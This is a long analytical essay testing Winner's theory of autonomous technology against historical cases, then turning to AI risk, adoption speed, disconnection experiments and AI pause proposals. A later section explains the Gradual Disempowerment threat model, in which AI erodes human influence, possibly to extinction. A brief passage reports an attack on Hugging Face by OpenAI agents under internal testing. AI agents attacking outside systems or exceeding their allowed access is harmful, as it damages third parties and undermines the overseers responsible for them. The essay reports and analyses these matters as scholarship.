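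Each kind of claim needs different evidence. A clear exception would weaken the claim that a mechanism is a law. A researcher would test a claim about norms by looking at what people argued about before they decided, and a claim about surprises by looking at what they knew at the time.

Buzzoni also argues that technology cannot be neatly separated from the rest of culture. This makes Winner's claims harder to test, because he counts people and organisations as part of technology. "Technology changed the organisation's goals" may then mean only that one part of an organisation influenced another. A test has to specify which equipment and which goal are involved.

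### Pitt's objection

The philosopher Joseph Pitt thinks the idea of autonomous technology distracts from the decisions that people make. In *The autonomy of technology* (1987), he argues that the phrase commits anyone who uses it to a fundamentally wrong approach. In a later exchange, *The Author Replies*, he says he can find cars, power stations and government offices, but no single thing called Technology. He lists large projects that people abandoned, including a highway in Toronto and the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant American particle accelerator. He says people can also give up a way of life. A New York stockbroker, for example, could become a subsistence farmer in Texas if he were willing to accept the consequences.

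Pitt's 1987 chapter is about Ellul, and his criticism of Winner concerns *The Whale and the Reactor*. He admits that he did not discuss Winner's first book, *Autonomous Technology*. Winner could reply that he agrees people make the decisions, and that his examples are particular systems too. Winner wants to know whether other people in the same position would have decided differently, and showing that someone made a decision doesn't settle that.

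Pitt's examples are also easy cases. Congress cancelled the Super Collider in 1993, after spending about $2 billion, but nobody's daily life depended on it. The historian Thomas Hughes argued that society shapes young technical systems more easily than mature ones, which acquire what he called momentum. The cancellation of an unfinished project is therefore weak evidence about whether people could give up the electricity grid.

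Baird (2000), in *Organic Necessity*, accepts for the sake of argument that human decisions drive technology, but points out that every decision starts from equipment and values that people inherited rather than chose. His example is the qwerty keyboard, which he had to learn in 1970 although he disliked it. He says its designers wanted to slow typists down because early typewriters could not keep up, and that the layout survived because so many people and machines already used it.

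This shows that history limits choice, but not that technology is special, because laws, religions and languages limit choice too. The keyboard example is also disputed. In 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis questioned the evidence that rival layouts were faster. If they are right, people may keep qwerty because they would gain very little by switching. Following Pitt's remark about price, researchers can estimate what people would lose by refusing a technology, which is easier than measuring whether they are "free" or "forced".

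### A test for each mechanism

Researchers could test drift by finding out what share of a technology's later harms somebody had predicted in writing. One team would list the harms that experts now accept. Another, without seeing the list, would collect predictions from company files, official reports and newspapers that date from before the technology spread. If the documents predicted 8 of 10 harms on the list, that would be evidence against drift, unless they also predicted many harms that never happened. With 192 such false warnings, only 4% of all the warnings would have been right, and officials could hardly have acted on them all.

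It also matters who wrote the warning. If it was in the manufacturer's own files, managers probably knew about the harm and went ahead anyway. If it was in an obscure pamphlet, somebody understood the danger but had no influence. A low share of cases with written warnings would support drift, though the company may also have avoided putting its worries on paper.

A goal stated only after the equipment existed may be a sign of reverse adaptation, because someone may have invented it to justify the equipment. But later goals can also be legitimate. Theodore Maiman built the first working laser in 1960, and people later found uses for lasers in eye surgery and supermarket checkouts that benefited patients and shoppers without requiring anyone to lower their standards. Researchers should therefore also check how an organisation responds when a cheaper way to reach its goal appears. If it adopts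 the cheaper way, it has kept its goal, but if it rejects it and redefines the goal so that only its existing equipment will do, it has adapted its ends to its means.

Winner's example of the manned bomber gives a mixed result on this test. In June 1977 President Carter cancelled production of the B-1 bomber, arguing that cruise missiles launched from older planes could do the job for less. Test flights continued, and in 1981 President Reagan revived the programme, which produced 100 planes. The revival looks like the "endless crusade" for a new bomber that Winner described, but Reagan had campaigned for a stronger military and may simply have wanted more weapons than Carter did. The two presidents' opposite decisions count against the claim that anyone in power would take roughly the same steps.

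Someone can test the imperative by withholding a supposedly essential input and seeing whether the system stops or people find a substitute. This sometimes happens in war. In early 1942 Japan captured the plantations that had supplied about 90% of America's natural rubber. American vehicles and aircraft did not stop, because the government paid for factories that were making roughly 700,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year by 1944. Natural rubber was therefore replaceable, but replacing it required a whole new industry, as Winner would expect. A fair test therefore has to record what the substitute needs. The imperative is weak if people can replace an input with something they already have, and much stronger if they must build another large system to do it.

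Comparing countries can provide similar evidence about institutions. *technological inevitability* (2008) discusses Frank Dobbin's research on the different ways the United States, Britain and France developed their railways. It also argues that other arrangements could have handled Chicago's grain trade roughly as well as the grain elevators and futures market that grew up there. The railway evidence is better because the three countries tried different arrangements, while the argument about Chicago relies on alternatives that were not tried there.

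### The systems that never grew

Winner's cases include railways, the oil industry and the power companies, all of which became enormous. Anyone who studies only systems that grew this large cannot tell whether size had anything to do with the change in their goals.

| | Number | Goals that changed, if size matters | Goals that changed, if size makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grew large | 30 | 24 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
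| Stayed small or closed | 70 | 14 (20%) | 56 (80%) |

A historian of large systems sees the same 24 cases in both columns and may conclude that growth changes goals, but can't test that conclusion without the 70 forgotten systems. Pitt's abandoned projects have the opposite bias, as would a sample of only technologies that people refused. Testing Dafoe's theory of competition risks a related mistake, because historians usually know most about the societies that survived.

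A fair sample would come from a list compiled before anyone knew the outcomes. American utilities, for example, ordered about 250 nuclear reactors and cancelled nearly half of them. A researcher could draw at random from the full list of orders, including those for reactors that closed early or were never finished. Two people would then judge each case separately, to see whether they agreed on what counted as a changed goal.

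The researcher should also fix the scale of the study in advance, because otherwise a critic of technology and a defender could each choose the scale that favored their view. The historian Thomas Misa noticed that claims of technological determinism tend to come from studies of whole societies, and that studies of single firms tend to contradict them, though small studies can miss large trends. He recommended studying institutions at an intermediate level, such as those between a firm and its market.

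### A prediction for the end of 2028

American federal agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. The 2024 inventory had more than 1,700 entries, and agencies had to state each entry's intended purpose and expected benefits. The inventory leaves out the Pentagon but is close to a fair list, because agencies wrote it before they knew which uses would succeed. Agencies also have no shareholders, so their own profit cannot explain what they do, although the companies that sell them software still have a financial interest.

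Suppose researchers draw a random sample of systems in use at agencies and check on 31 December 2028 whether each has achieved its expected benefit. From those that have not, they take 50 large systems, each with more than 1,000 users, and 50 smaller ones. They then count how often an agency kept the system but justified it by a different benefit, such as the number of staff using it. They would not count an agency that dropped the system or kept trying to achieve the original benefit.

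Winner's hypothesis predicts that this will happen more often with the large systems. If it happened with 25 of them and 15 of the small ones, the gap would be 20 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap that big in the predicted direction only about 2% of the time. A gap of zero, or a higher rate among the small systems, would count against the hypothesis, because such a result would also occur only about 2% of the time if the true gap were 20 points. A gap between zero and 20 points would leave the question open.

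Such a result would apply to AI in civilian agencies over four years, not to railways over a century. Agencies with large systems may also have more skilled publicists, who are better at finding new benefits to announce, so researchers should compare large and small systems within the same agency where they can. Before looking at the results, they would have to remove entries with goals as vague as "improve efficiency", since nobody could show that an agency had missed such a goal.

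## Have these mechanisms caused catastrophes, or only waste?

A civilian agency that keeps an AI system after it has failed wastes public money, but it probably kills nobody. People who warn about runaway technology often have something much worse in mind. Their warnings cover three levels of outcome:

- Waste: people lose money, time or materials that they could have put to better use.
- Mass harm: very many people die or suffer lasting injury, but society recovers.
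- Irreversible collapse: humanity dies out, or permanently loses the ability to direct its own future.

The table sorts some well-known cases by the mechanism that might have contributed to them.

| Case | Possible mechanism | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Drift | Mass harm |
| CFCs | Drift | Mass harm, largely averted |
| Climate change | Drift | Mass harm, still growing |
| Mobilisation in 1914 | Technological imperative | Mass harm |
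| Unfinished reactors in the Pacific Northwest | Technological imperative | Waste |
| Body counts in Vietnam | Reverse adaptation | Mass harm |
| Grain quotas in China's Great Leap Forward | Reverse adaptation | Mass harm |
| Weapons built to suit their makers | Reverse adaptation | Mostly waste |

In several of these cases, ideology, error or deliberate choice explains more than the mechanism does.

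### Leaded petrol

In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and petrol stations began selling the new fuel two years later. Arab News' *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* reports that in 1924 dozens of workers at a Standard Oil refinery went to hospital and five died after convulsions. The next year the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop very gradually, and that by the time the public noticed, nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol, often in cars that could run on nothing else. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban but asked for more research, and for decades the industry paid for most of it. By the 1970s almost all petrol contained lead.

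*Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that 99.8% of young American children in the late 1970s had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. American authorities now investigate when a child's level reaches 3.5. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that leaded petrol lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total. That averages about 2.6 points for each of some 320 million people, though people who grew up when lead levels were highest lost more.

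Estimates of deaths are less certain. UNEP (2021), the United Nations' environment agency, says the worldwide ban on leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in global burden of diseases attributable to lead exposure*, estimated that lead from all sources caused 0.9 million deaths in 2019. Both figures can be right, because UNEP's is an estimate of the deaths that would occur if the world still used leaded petrol. But *Global burden of cardiovascular disease attributable to lead exposure* reports that newer estimates of deaths from lead are much higher than older ones, so neither figure is precise.

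Drift explains how leaded gasoline became so hard to abandon. Car makers designed engines for it, refiners built plants to make it, and drivers had little else to buy. Ignorance also mattered. Doctors had known about severe lead poisoning for centuries, but according to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, the first convincing evidence that low doses reduce IQ came in 1979. Deliberate choice explains much of the rest. The companies knew in 1924 that their additive could kill, and they chose to sell it before anyone knew what small amounts would do to children. Ignorance was an even weaker excuse after 1979. Yet Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021) reports that 117 countries were still using the fuel less than 20 years before Algeria became the last to stop, in 2021.

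Children benefited quickly once a government acted, although older children did not regain the IQ points they had already lost. Shanghai began to phase out leaded petrol in 1997. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that the share of the city's children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from 57.8% that year to 25.7% a year later.

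### CFCs and the climate

CFCs are a much purer case of drift. Chemists developed them in the late 1920s to replace toxic or flammable refrigerants, and nobody then had reason to think about the upper atmosphere. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which led to a worldwide phase-out.

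Slides published by CHE (2013), an environmental health network, cite a United Nations estimate that action since 1987 has avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. The ozone layer is recovering, although scientists do not expect the Antarctic hole to close until the 2060s. The treaty came thirteen years after the first serious warning, a faster response than the one to leaded petrol. A few companies made most CFCs, and they could develop and sell substitutes instead.

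Few such substitutes existed for coal, oil and gas, which supplied most of the world's energy. People who bought steam engines and cars didn't intend to warm the planet, so climate change began as drift. But Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that burning coal could raise temperatures, and scientific advisers warned President Johnson about it in 1965. More than half of all carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have occurred since 1990, when the United Nations' climate panel published its first report, so ignorance of the danger does little to explain them. Voters wanted cheap energy, companies lobbied to go on selling it, and each country bore the cost of its own cuts while the whole world shared the benefit.

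The World Health Organization has estimated that climate change will cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. Much of the warming will last for centuries after emissions stop, so anyone who counts climate change as a harm from which society recovers is making a prediction.

### War by timetable

The First World War killed about nine million soldiers and millions of civilians. The British historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that railway timetables had imposed it on Europe's statesmen. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and its generals planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia could bring its whole army to the front. Once Russia began to mobilise (to call up its reservists and send them to the border by train), every day of talks left Germany less time to defeat France. *Who Really Started the First World War?* (RealClearBooks, 2011)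 summarises Taylor's view as an automatic process that largely took decisions away from politicians. Each country had meant its plans to frighten the others into keeping the peace, but, as Taylor wrote in *War by Time-Table*, this deterrent failed.

This would be a technological imperative with terrible results. Germany had chosen a plan that depended on railways and speed, so it had to do what the plan required, including attacking France over a quarrel in the Balkans.

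The American historian Marc Trachtenberg accepts part of this. In his essay in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), he calls it "largely correct" that Russia's general mobilisation on 30 July cut short talks that might have succeeded. But he points out that the talks had begun only because military preparations had made war likely. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, thought Russia was bluffing until 29 July, when he learned that it had partly mobilised. That news pushed him towards peace, and at three the next morning he told Austria to negotiate.

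Trachtenberg also shows that people knew what they were risking. Russia's leaders tried to keep secret the first military steps they took on 24 and 25 July, which they would hardly have done if they had thought them harmless. He suggests that the timetable story has always appealed to people because it excuses the politicians. In their replies to him, Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker put more of the blame on Germany. Copeland argues that its leaders preferred a European war to a negotiated settlement because they expected Russia to become too strong to fight later.

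Leaders could also overrule the plans. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes how the French president, Raymond Poincaré, accepted a military disadvantage by keeping his troops ten kilometres behind the border so that France would look like the victim. When the Kaiser asked on 1 August whether the German army could go east instead of attacking France, his chief of staff said it was impossible. A German railway general later published a detailed plan to show that the trains could have taken it there.

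The timetables help explain why a Balkan crisis spread across Europe within days, but not why governments accepted the risk of war. 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914* gives more weight to the belief, shared by all the great powers, that a major war was coming sooner or later. This is close to Merton's example of two countries that arm because each thinks war is inevitable.

Even a mistaken account of a mechanism may do some good. The National Interest's *The Great War* rejects the timetable theory as told in Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, but says that her book helped considerably during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy had read it and was determined not to stumble into a war in the same way.

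### Body counts and grain quotas

American commanders in Vietnam rarely tried to hold territory, so they measured progress by counting dead enemies. General William Westmoreland hoped to kill enemy troops faster than North Vietnam could replace them. Officers knew that high counts helped their careers. In one operation in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, a division reported nearly 11,000 enemy dead but captured only about 750 weapons. An army inspector later estimated that there were 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

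Campbell's law predicts part of this, since officers inflated the number their superiors rewarded. It came closer to reverse adaptation when commanders treated killing as progress because their army, with its artillery and aircraft, was good at it. Successive presidents chose to fight the war because they wanted to stop communism, so body counts did not cause it. Most of the killing would probably have happened under another measure of success, but the counts plausibly account for some of the civilian deaths in operations like this one.

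Quotas did far more damage in China. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise within a few years. Local officials competed to report record harvests, and the state took grain based on what it expected villages to produce. In 1959 it collected about 40% of the harvest, up from about a quarter in 1957, though it later sold some of the grain back to the countryside.

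Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) found that during the famine, unlike in other years, more people died in regions that grew more food per head. They blame quotas that could not adjust when harvests fell. Suppose two villages each need 100 tonnes to feed themselves, and the state estimates each harvest in advance and sets the quota at everything above 100 tonnes.

| | Expected harvest | Quota | Harvest after a 15% fall | Left for the village |
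|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer village | 200 | 100 | 170 | 70 |
| Poorer village | 120 | 20 | 102 | 82 |

The richer village has less to eat, though its fields produced more. If local officials had also exaggerated the expected harvest, both villages would have even less.

Meng and colleagues give a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths. The quotas they describe explain how food disappeared from places that had grown it, but not why the government carried on. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign. Mao dismissed him and ordered a purge of people with similar views, after which few officials dared to report hunger. Ideology and fear therefore allowed a bad system of measurement to cause one of the worst famines in history. The leadership eventually retreated and in 1961 began to import grain on a large scale.

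Weapons built to suit their makers have mostly wasted money. In 2012 the US Army's chief of staff told Congress that he did not need more Abrams tanks for the time being. Congress voted for them anyway, partly to keep the factory in Lima, Ohio, open, and the army said it would rather have spent the $436 million on something else. There was an argument for keeping the factory open, since skilled workers leave when a factory closes and the country may need them in a later war. But politicians also said openly that they wanted jobs in their districts, so the tank had not changed their goals.

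### How reliable were the warnings?

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes on whether governments could have acted sooner against such hazards. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that in some of the 14 case studies in the first volume (2001), officials ignored even warnings that the agency calls "loud and late". British factory inspectors described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999.

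Officials who wait often say they want to avoid a false alarm. For the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had cited as false alarms. They concluded that only four clearly were: swine flu in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of American maize. In many of the others, the risk turned out to be real or scientists still disagreed about it.

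Hansen and Tickner looked only at alarms that somebody had called false, and some of those alarms are still open questions rather than confirmed dangers, so their result doesn't mean that 95% of warnings are right. Nobody has a list of all the forgotten warnings. The agency's case studies have a similar limit, since it chose hazards that had proved serious. The 88 cases do show that critics who complained of needless alarms had surprisingly few good examples.

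### Does a record without extinctions mean the risk is low?

Over the past two centuries, people have wasted money on technology many times and caused mass harm with it several times, but they have not caused human extinction. This record suggests that a typical failure to steer technology will be expensive rather than fatal, but it is much weaker evidence about the worst possible failure.

One difficulty is that 200 years is a short time. If technology had carried a 1.5% chance of causing extinction each year, the chance of surviving the whole period would have been

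0.985²⁰⁰ = about 5%

which is unlikely but not absurd. At the same yearly risk, the chance of extinction in the next century would be 78%. There is no good reason to think the risk has been anywhere near that high, but the absence of extinctions cannot by itself rule it out. Humans have survived natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes for some 300,000 years, which is much better evidence that those dangers are small. It says little about machines that nobody had built before.

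The historical record also couldn't include a human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down. If there were a thousand planets, some with safe technologies and some with very dangerous ones, every historian on a surviving planet would report that no technology had ever wiped out her species. Philosophers disagree about whether her survival should make her somewhat more confident that her planet is safe, but she can't treat the absence of extinctions as she would treat the absence of, say, bridge collapses.

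People can record near misses. The Nobel-winning chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that industry might have used bromine instead of chlorine in its refrigerants. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively, and he thought it would have opened an ozone hole over the whole world, in every season, by the 1970s, before scientists knew what to look for. He attributed the escape more to luck than to wisdom. Such a hole might not have ended civilisation, but the near miss suggests that the Montreal Protocol makes correcting drift look easier than it was.

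A count of cases also leaves out how much harm each one did. One famine in China did more harm than all the unwanted tanks and abandoned reactors together, so these mechanisms would still be worrying even if 99 in 100 failures only wasted money.

### Will institutions still need people?

In the worst historical cases, governments eventually needed the people they were harming, which limited the harm. China's leaders, for example, could not run the country without peasants to grow grain. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove this limit without a sudden takeover or rebellion by machines.

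They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, but not automatically. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also just by being necessary. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers and consumer spending is around 70% of the economy, so a company has to attract workers and please customers. If AI did most of the work more cheaply, a strike would stop very little, and people without wages would buy less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what voters thought. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that did not.

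Each loss would also make the others harder to resist. Companies that grew rich from AI could use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, and weaken laws that might have protected workers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay comfortable but have little say, and a worse one in which they cannot afford land, energy or food. They think the worse one could plausibly end in human extinction.

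This resembles Winner's drift in that nobody chooses the result, and reverse adaptation in that institutions end up serving what the machines can do. Kulveit and colleagues add an account of why earlier episodes stopped short of collapse. They accept that states committed atrocities while they still depended on people. They claim only that this dependence eventually set a limit, and in China tens of millions of people died before it was reached.

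Governments have reasons to look after people besides needing their work. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom do no paid work, because pensioners vote and because younger people expect to grow old. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those votes count only while the state needs the cooperation of its workers and soldiers. Oil-dependent states offer a partial test. The political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy, as their theory would suggest. Yet Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has remained one. If AI is similar, a lot may depend on how strong a country's institutions are before the money arrives.

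Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that *Gradual Disempowerment* is technologically determinist. He cites Winner's book in describing determinism, and says that in *Gradual Disempowerment* every feedback makes matters worse and people do little to prevent disaster. He expects people to organise, resist and argue over what AI means, so its spread may stall, diverge between countries or reverse.

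The halts to data centres in Texas and New York, and the Texan election that followed, support him on this point. But the voters there still had influence, and most had jobs. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a time when such people have less power, so early resistance cannot refute them, though it might lead to laws that prevent that time from coming.

Jedlička's alternative is not especially reassuring either. He thinks the greatest disruption may come from people's expectation of very powerful AI, before anyone has built it. When governments all believe that a decisive struggle is near, they may go to war, as Europe's did in 1914.

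### Does slow adoption leave time to correct mistakes?

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, making products with it, and the spread of those products through society. In Narayanan's slides on the essay, which have the same title, language models are the invention, AI code editors are a product, and individuals who use them to make simple apps are early adopters. A model that does well in an exam is still a long way from changing how a hospital works, because somebody has to build a reliable product and then staff, managers and regulators have to trust it.

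Narayanan and Kapoor think AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. If they are right, institutions will have time to notice harm and respond, much as they did with car exhausts. They recommend resilience over measures that depend on predicting a particular disaster. Resilience means being able to limit damage and recover from it, whatever its source.

Critics, including Scott Alexander in 2025, replied that AI is different. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) repeats many of his points with newer evidence. It also claims that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which, even if true, has no bearing on whether the essay is right. The legal review Jotwell makes the more useful point that the argument for patience does not extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes.

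New models don't settle the matter either. When GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, some took it as support for the essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor called this strange, because their thesis does not depend on how good one model is. By the same reasoning, the much stronger models of 2026 do not refute the thesis, which has to be judged by how people use them.

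Business use still looks fairly normal. Companies have adopted AI agents and coding tools, but there is little sign yet of higher profits or more users. Several companies rewarded staff for using tokens but soon stopped.

The American military fits the theory badly. War is among the most dangerous settings, yet by early 2026 the Pentagon was relying on Claude and wanted new models within weeks of their release. Competition with other countries gave it a reason to hurry that a hospital does not have. The Pentagon did manage to remove Claude, as Narayanan and Kapoor could point out, but it did so because of a dispute about terms, not because anyone had found and corrected a dangerous mistake.

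Slow adoption gives people time to correct harms that come from using a product, but the attack on Hugging Face did not depend on customers adopting anything. OpenAI was still testing the agents responsible internally. The damage was limited, and OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards, which is the kind of recovery that Narayanan and Kapoor hope for. A more capable system might do damage that is harder to recover from.

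The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly overtakes humanity. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a much more general and capable kind, and that if this happened soon, the result would not be normal. They disagreed about how likely it was to happen soon.

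## How does Winner's remedy compare with proposals to pause AI?

People who think a much more capable kind of AI could arrive soon often want developers to stop before they build it. At the end of *Autonomous Technology*, Winner instead proposes that people temporarily stop using some of the technology they already have. He calls this "epistemological Luddism". The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and epistemology is the theory of knowledge. Winner wants to switch machines off, without smashing them, to find out what they do to people.

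Winner starts from a remark by Glenn Seaborg, a nuclear chemist, that people built technology and can therefore tear it down or modify it at will. He calls this almost pure fantasy, because in practice people keep adding technologies and drop old ones only when they are obsolete. But he asks what would happen if someone acted on Seaborg's claim.

### Disconnecting in order to learn

In the simplest version, a group agrees in advance to give up a device such as the car, television or telephone for a while. Winner expects the members to suffer withdrawal, much as addicts do, and wants them to record their discomforts and sudden "needs" as "prime data". They can then work out how they came to depend on the device, and decide whether to take it back and on what terms.

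A factory, school or public agency could do the same by disconnecting an important link in its systems. Winner admits that the most likely result is chaos, but thinks this might show what the institution is for. He rules out anything that would endanger life or safety.

Winner says the most significant option is to stop repairing systems as they break down. His examples of systems that people prop up at great expense include motorways, water supplies and sewers. Letting these systems fail would conflict with his own rule about safety, since people would soon fall ill in a city without working sewers. It would also be a poor experiment, because the residents have not agreed to it and there is no plan to restore their services.

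Winner has kept using the simpler version. In a 2020 interview, he said he asks his students to give up a technology they depend on for a week and write down what happens. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who interviewed him, concludes in *Epistemological Luddism* (2021) that Winner offers modest tests instead of grand designs. That description fits the interview better than Winner's book, which also covers factories and whole cities. Nordmann also counts thought experiments as tests, such as the one prompted by seeing a whale and a nuclear reactor side by side on the Californian coast. But going without a phone for a week can reveal effects that a person would not have imagined.

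### Winner's design principles

Winner hopes that people would use what they learned to build better technology, and suggests three rules for it:

- Non-experts should be able to understand it.
- People should be able to change it easily, so that it does not fix their lives in one pattern.
- It should create as little dependency as possible, because people who need a system to survive are not free to alter it.

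He also wants the people who will live with a technology to help plan it.

Anyone can type a question into a chatbot, but it does badly on Winner's first rule, intelligibility, because even its developers cannot fully explain its answers. Its developer can change it overnight and its users cannot stop the change, so it meets the second rule, flexibility, better for the developer than for the users.

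Winner doubts that his rules will achieve much. He says they have "overtones of utopianism and unreality", and that existing technologies occupy the space and resources that better ones would need. There is also no body of knowledge about how to build the alternatives. He points to the counterculture of the late 1960s, whose members changed their clothes and music but left the systems they lived in untouched. This is why he wants people to start by disconnecting something.

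### What happened when people disconnected

Economists have since run an experiment much like Winner's. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid randomly chosen Facebook users $102 each to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, some of which they spent watching television alone or seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news than users who had kept their accounts, but their political views were less polarised and they were slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations. Afterwards they used Facebook about 22% less than the others and wanted less money to give it up again, apparently because they had learned that they needed it less than they thought.

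Someone who quits alone may mostly learn what it is like to be left out. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed on it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, including themselves. A trial by a whole group can therefore have a different result from a trial by one person, which is a good reason for Winner's advance agreement.

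Schools can disconnect a whole group at once. In *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026) studied American schools that made pupils lock their phones in pouches during the day. The comparison covered more than 43,000 schools over three years, according to Stanford's *National study of school cellphone bans shows benefits are not immediate*. Phone use fell substantially. In the first year pupils were less happy and got into more trouble, but later the trouble faded and they became happier than before. Average test scores hardly changed.

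Many teachers and pupils had told the researchers that phone use at school drove much of the online bullying, but the study found that the pouches had little effect on it. Brian Jacob, one of the researchers, suspects that some pupils switched to laptops and that others went back to passing notes and daydreaming, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Lockable phone pouches in schools improve student well-being over time* (2026).

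Two European studies found no gain in well-being. *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing* compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools. Pupils at schools that restricted phones used them about 40 minutes less during school hours, but not measurably less over the whole day. In the Netherlands, *Disconnect To Reconnect* found that pupils were no better off when a ban covered breaks as well as lessons, and felt less connected to their teachers. Both studies compared different schools at one time, so they could have missed a slow improvement like the one seen in America.

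Australia has acted on a much larger scale. Since 10 December 2025, it has required the biggest social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Its online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 before the ban and about three months into it. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share using social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to an eSafety press release (2026).

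In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) followed 408 teenagers and compared those just under 16 with those just over. They found no clear difference in social media use, but they had designed the study to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Daily use did fall from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16.

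Australia has not yet shown what happens when children live without social media, because most of them still have it. Half of the children who kept an account told eSafety that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. In an editorial summarised by BMJ Group, Amrit Kaur Purba warns against confusing a policy's effectiveness with how well it has been implemented. Parliament passed tougher enforcement laws in September 2026, according to Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?* (2026).

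The ban has still revealed changes that few people were looking for. Daily use of messaging apps rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media from 23.3% to 33.3%. Children also became less likely to think that those without social media were missing out, which might make it easier for more of them to leave it.

### Proposals to pause AI

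In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on the laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who had registered a new AI company that month. The leading companies did not agree to a pause.

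The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) asked for more. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, worked out how countries might enforce such a ban. Under its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training GPT-4 probably took about twenty times as many. Anyone who owned more than 16 H100s (powerful Nvidia AI chips), or the equivalent, would have to keep them at registered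 sites that inspectors could monitor. People could keep using existing AI.

By 2026 some people were talking about slowing AI rather than halting it. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed in September.

| Proposal | Target | Purpose | Duration | Who must agree | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's disconnection | A technology already in use | To learn what it does to people | Weeks or months | The people who give it up | Their decision to restore, change or drop it |
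| 2023 letter | Training of models beyond GPT-4 | To write safety rules | At least six months | All the main laboratories, or governments | Time, and agreed rules |
| 2025 statement | Superintelligence | To prevent disaster | Open-ended | Governments | Scientific consensus and public support |
| MIRI's treaty | Large training runs and some research | To prevent disaster | Open-ended | The United States, China and their partners | Confidence that development is safe |
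| Amodei's essay | The pace of frontier development | To reduce risk | Continuing | One company for outside evaluators, then the industry and governments | It is a slowdown, with no halt to lift |

Winner's remedy and the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on AI training both propose a limited break that people use to learn something. Under Winner's remedy, a group stops using a technology and studies itself. The letter's pause would have left existing tools running, so an office that had come to rely on GPT-4 would have noticed no change.

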